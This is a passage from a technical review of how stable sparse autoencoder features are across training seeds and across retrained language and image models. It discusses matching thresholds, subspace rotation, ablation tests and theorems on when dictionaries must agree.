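Features also reappear more often when SAEs are trained for longer. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data from the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that features will reappear. More training eventually stops helping. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 8% of features still reappeared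 in almost no other run after 10 billion tokens.

Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features in one layer of Pythia-70M were stable, whereas Jedryszek and Crook found that fewer than 10% in the same layer had a decoder match above 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as large, but that difference seems too small to account for the gap. Training length may explain part of it, since in the runs by Lim and colleagues the stable share of clearly classified features was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

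The share of stable features also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in an older design that penalises large coefficients, compared with 52% in TopK, which fixes the number of nonzero coefficients. However, the older design reconstructed less of the variance in the model's vectors (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

### Which features to trust

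A feature can have a convincing description and still not reappear when the dictionary is retrained. In one of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature would be active. The matching feature in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, but few features reappeared across seeds.

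How often a feature is active is a weak guide to whether it reappears, much as frequency is a weak guide for neighbour lists. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports that the most heavily used features recurred across five SAEs. But Lim and colleagues found that a randomly chosen stable feature was active more often than a randomly chosen unstable one in only about 61% of cases.

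They did better with a measure they call neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The stable feature had the higher crowding in about 82% of cases, and a combination of six measures ranked it higher in 87%. All six can be computed from a single run, so a researcher with one dictionary could use them to flag doubtful features. The researchers had instead expected isolated directions to be easier for every run to find. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to represent.

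### Matching directions can have different effects

Matched features also have to be active in the same places. Lim and colleagues checked this by correlating the coefficients of matched features over the same texts. The median correlation for stable features was 0.90, so most of them were active on the same tokens.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) describes a stricter test on image models, again with the model fixed. Li removed a feature from the model's internal vectors and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with its match from another SAE. The pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Across all matched pairs, including those with low cosines, 12% to 70% passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

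The calculation behind one of Li's screening rules shows how loose a threshold of 0.7 is. At the layer where the features act, the squared difference relative to the first feature's contribution is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients across tokens, and r is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. Even if the coefficients agree perfectly (ρ = 1) and r takes its best value, a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves an error of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, about twice the limit. Passing requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Features that meet the usual definition of "the same" may therefore not be interchangeable for someone who wants to edit a model.

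### Two bases for one plane

A feature may also disappear because another run describes the same part of the space differently. Suppose one run uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each pair is a basis for the same plane, which means that combinations of the two directions can produce any point in it. The vector (1, 3), for example, is

1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6)

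Here are the cosines between the directions:

| | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The best one-to-one matching gives both pairs a cosine of 0.6, below the 0.7 threshold, so the runs count as sharing no features even though they found the same plane. If the model's vectors cluster along two lines in the plane, sparsity favours the basis that follows those lines. If they are spread evenly, nothing favours either basis, and the result may depend on the random starting values.

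Real sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't allow negative coefficients, so they need at least three directions to cover a plane. Two runs can still cover the same plane with different directions. If one run spaces three directions 120° apart and another rotates all three by 60°, no direction from one run has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction from the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this happens in language models. They examined the unstable features of their GPT-2 dictionaries, those that reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accurately approximated another run's unstable features, so the subspace (the higher-dimensional equivalent of the plane) largely stayed the same even though the individual features changed.

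By the researchers' measure, the subspace of unstable features effectively occupies 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of a vector's squared length on average, so some of the overlap between runs is expected by chance.

The researchers then tested whether a choice between bases is enough to make features unstable. They generated artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different choices of basis can therefore produce unstable features, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

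When a feature is unstable for this reason, its name no longer applies after retraining, but a claim about the subspace may still hold. For example, a group of directions together may still carry information about punctuation. Losing the unstable features may also matter little, since removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

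### A useful decomposition or a list of true features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's internal space, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, several dictionaries can divide the same space differently and be equally good. If a complete list existed and SAEs could find it, two SAEs trained on the same vectors should learn the same features.

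Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should not so readily accept that features change between runs. Interpreting thousands of features takes a lot of work, which is wasted if the next run replaces them. They want consistency between runs to become a standard measure of an SAE's quality, and report a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model's internal vectors.

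That score does not contradict the 30% from Llama, because it is an average cosine after matching, while the 30% is the share of features above 0.7. The average is about 0.80 if 70% of pairs have a cosine of 0.97 and the rest have 0.40, but also if every pair has 0.80, in which case all the features count as shared.

Song and colleagues also prove that consistency is possible in principle. If different combinations of k features always produce different vectors, and two dictionaries both reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of vectors perfectly, the dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scale of their features. The theorem's guarantee uses k × C(F, k)² carefully chosen vectors, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of F. For their artificial example, with 16 features and k = 3, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800 vectors. They got a consistency of about 0.97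 with only 50,000, so the theorem uses more than necessary. But for 16,384 features and k = 64, the number has more than 300 digits, and real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem doesn't show that current SAEs should be consistent.

SAEs might also disagree even if a true list of features exists. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated data from known features, so there was a correct list to recover. TopK SAEs recovered 3,072 equally common features almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. With 9,216 features, the average fell to 0.23. Recovery also declined when some features were much rarer than others. A method that computes the best coefficients for each vector separately, instead of using an encoder, recovered nearly all the features in every setting. It also improved agreement between seeds on real models.

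Peng and colleagues argue that true "atomic" features exist. In their theory, a small dictionary recovers the most common ones and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones. This fits their finding that about 73% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had matches in all five larger dictionaries. Large dictionaries had more matched features, but a smaller share of their features matched, which also fits the theory if the rarest features are the hardest to recover. However, the theory assumes that every vector is exactly a sum of a limited number of atomic features, and matches between dictionaries cannot establish that.

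Higher consistency is not always an improvement. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, which raised the proportion of features still in use that were strictly shared from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features in the setting where they tested how well features could steer the model. At those rates, the number of shared features would rise only from at most about 330 to about 600.

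Features can also match because their SAEs started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, shared a seed. They warn that an earlier report of matching features in neighbouring layers probably depended on this.

### Retraining the language model itself

Direct tests of whether a named feature returns in a retrained language model are hard to find. They are also harder to design than tests on a single model. The new model has different coordinates, so the researcher must first align the two spaces or compare when features are active on the same texts. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is also new, which adds another source of variation. A fair test would train at least two SAEs on each of two language models. If, for example, 50% of features reappeared between SAEs trained on the same model and 45% between SAEs trained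 on different models, most of the instability would come from the SAEs.

The closest evidence is indirect. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares the concepts in two copies of an image model whose final training, on bird photographs, used different random seeds. The concepts differed somewhat between the copies, with an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for two models with different pretraining. Because the copies shared their pretraining, this comparison may understate how much concepts change when a model is retrained from scratch.

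*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies four small language models trained with different seeds. It maps tokens by how they relate to the models' attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in a text. The large-scale layout of the map was very similar across seeds and always included a "fin" of spacing tokens. This is evidence that broad structure reappears after retraining, but the study did not test whether any single named direction does.

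Peng and colleagues compared feature dictionaries for two different embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron. Of the about 131,000 features in each, 11,000 (about 8%) had a counterpart in the other whose activity on the same texts correlated at 0.7 or higher. The matches included features for trade tariffs and comments in source code. Retrained copies of one model would probably share more features, but this comparison doesn't measure how many more.

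Probe directions are easier to study because fitting a probe adds less variation. A logistic regression with a standard penalty has only one best solution for a given set of vectors and labels, so refitting it on the same model gives the same direction. The PolyPythias probes described earlier performed similarly across retrained models, but that does not show that the angles between their directions stayed the same. A claim such as "the sentiment direction is close to the politeness direction" depends on those angles.

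The PolyPythias models would allow such a test. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses nine of the smallest ones to look for attention heads that help with ambiguous words, checking each model at 154 stages of training. A researcher could use the same design for a probe direction or an SAE feature.
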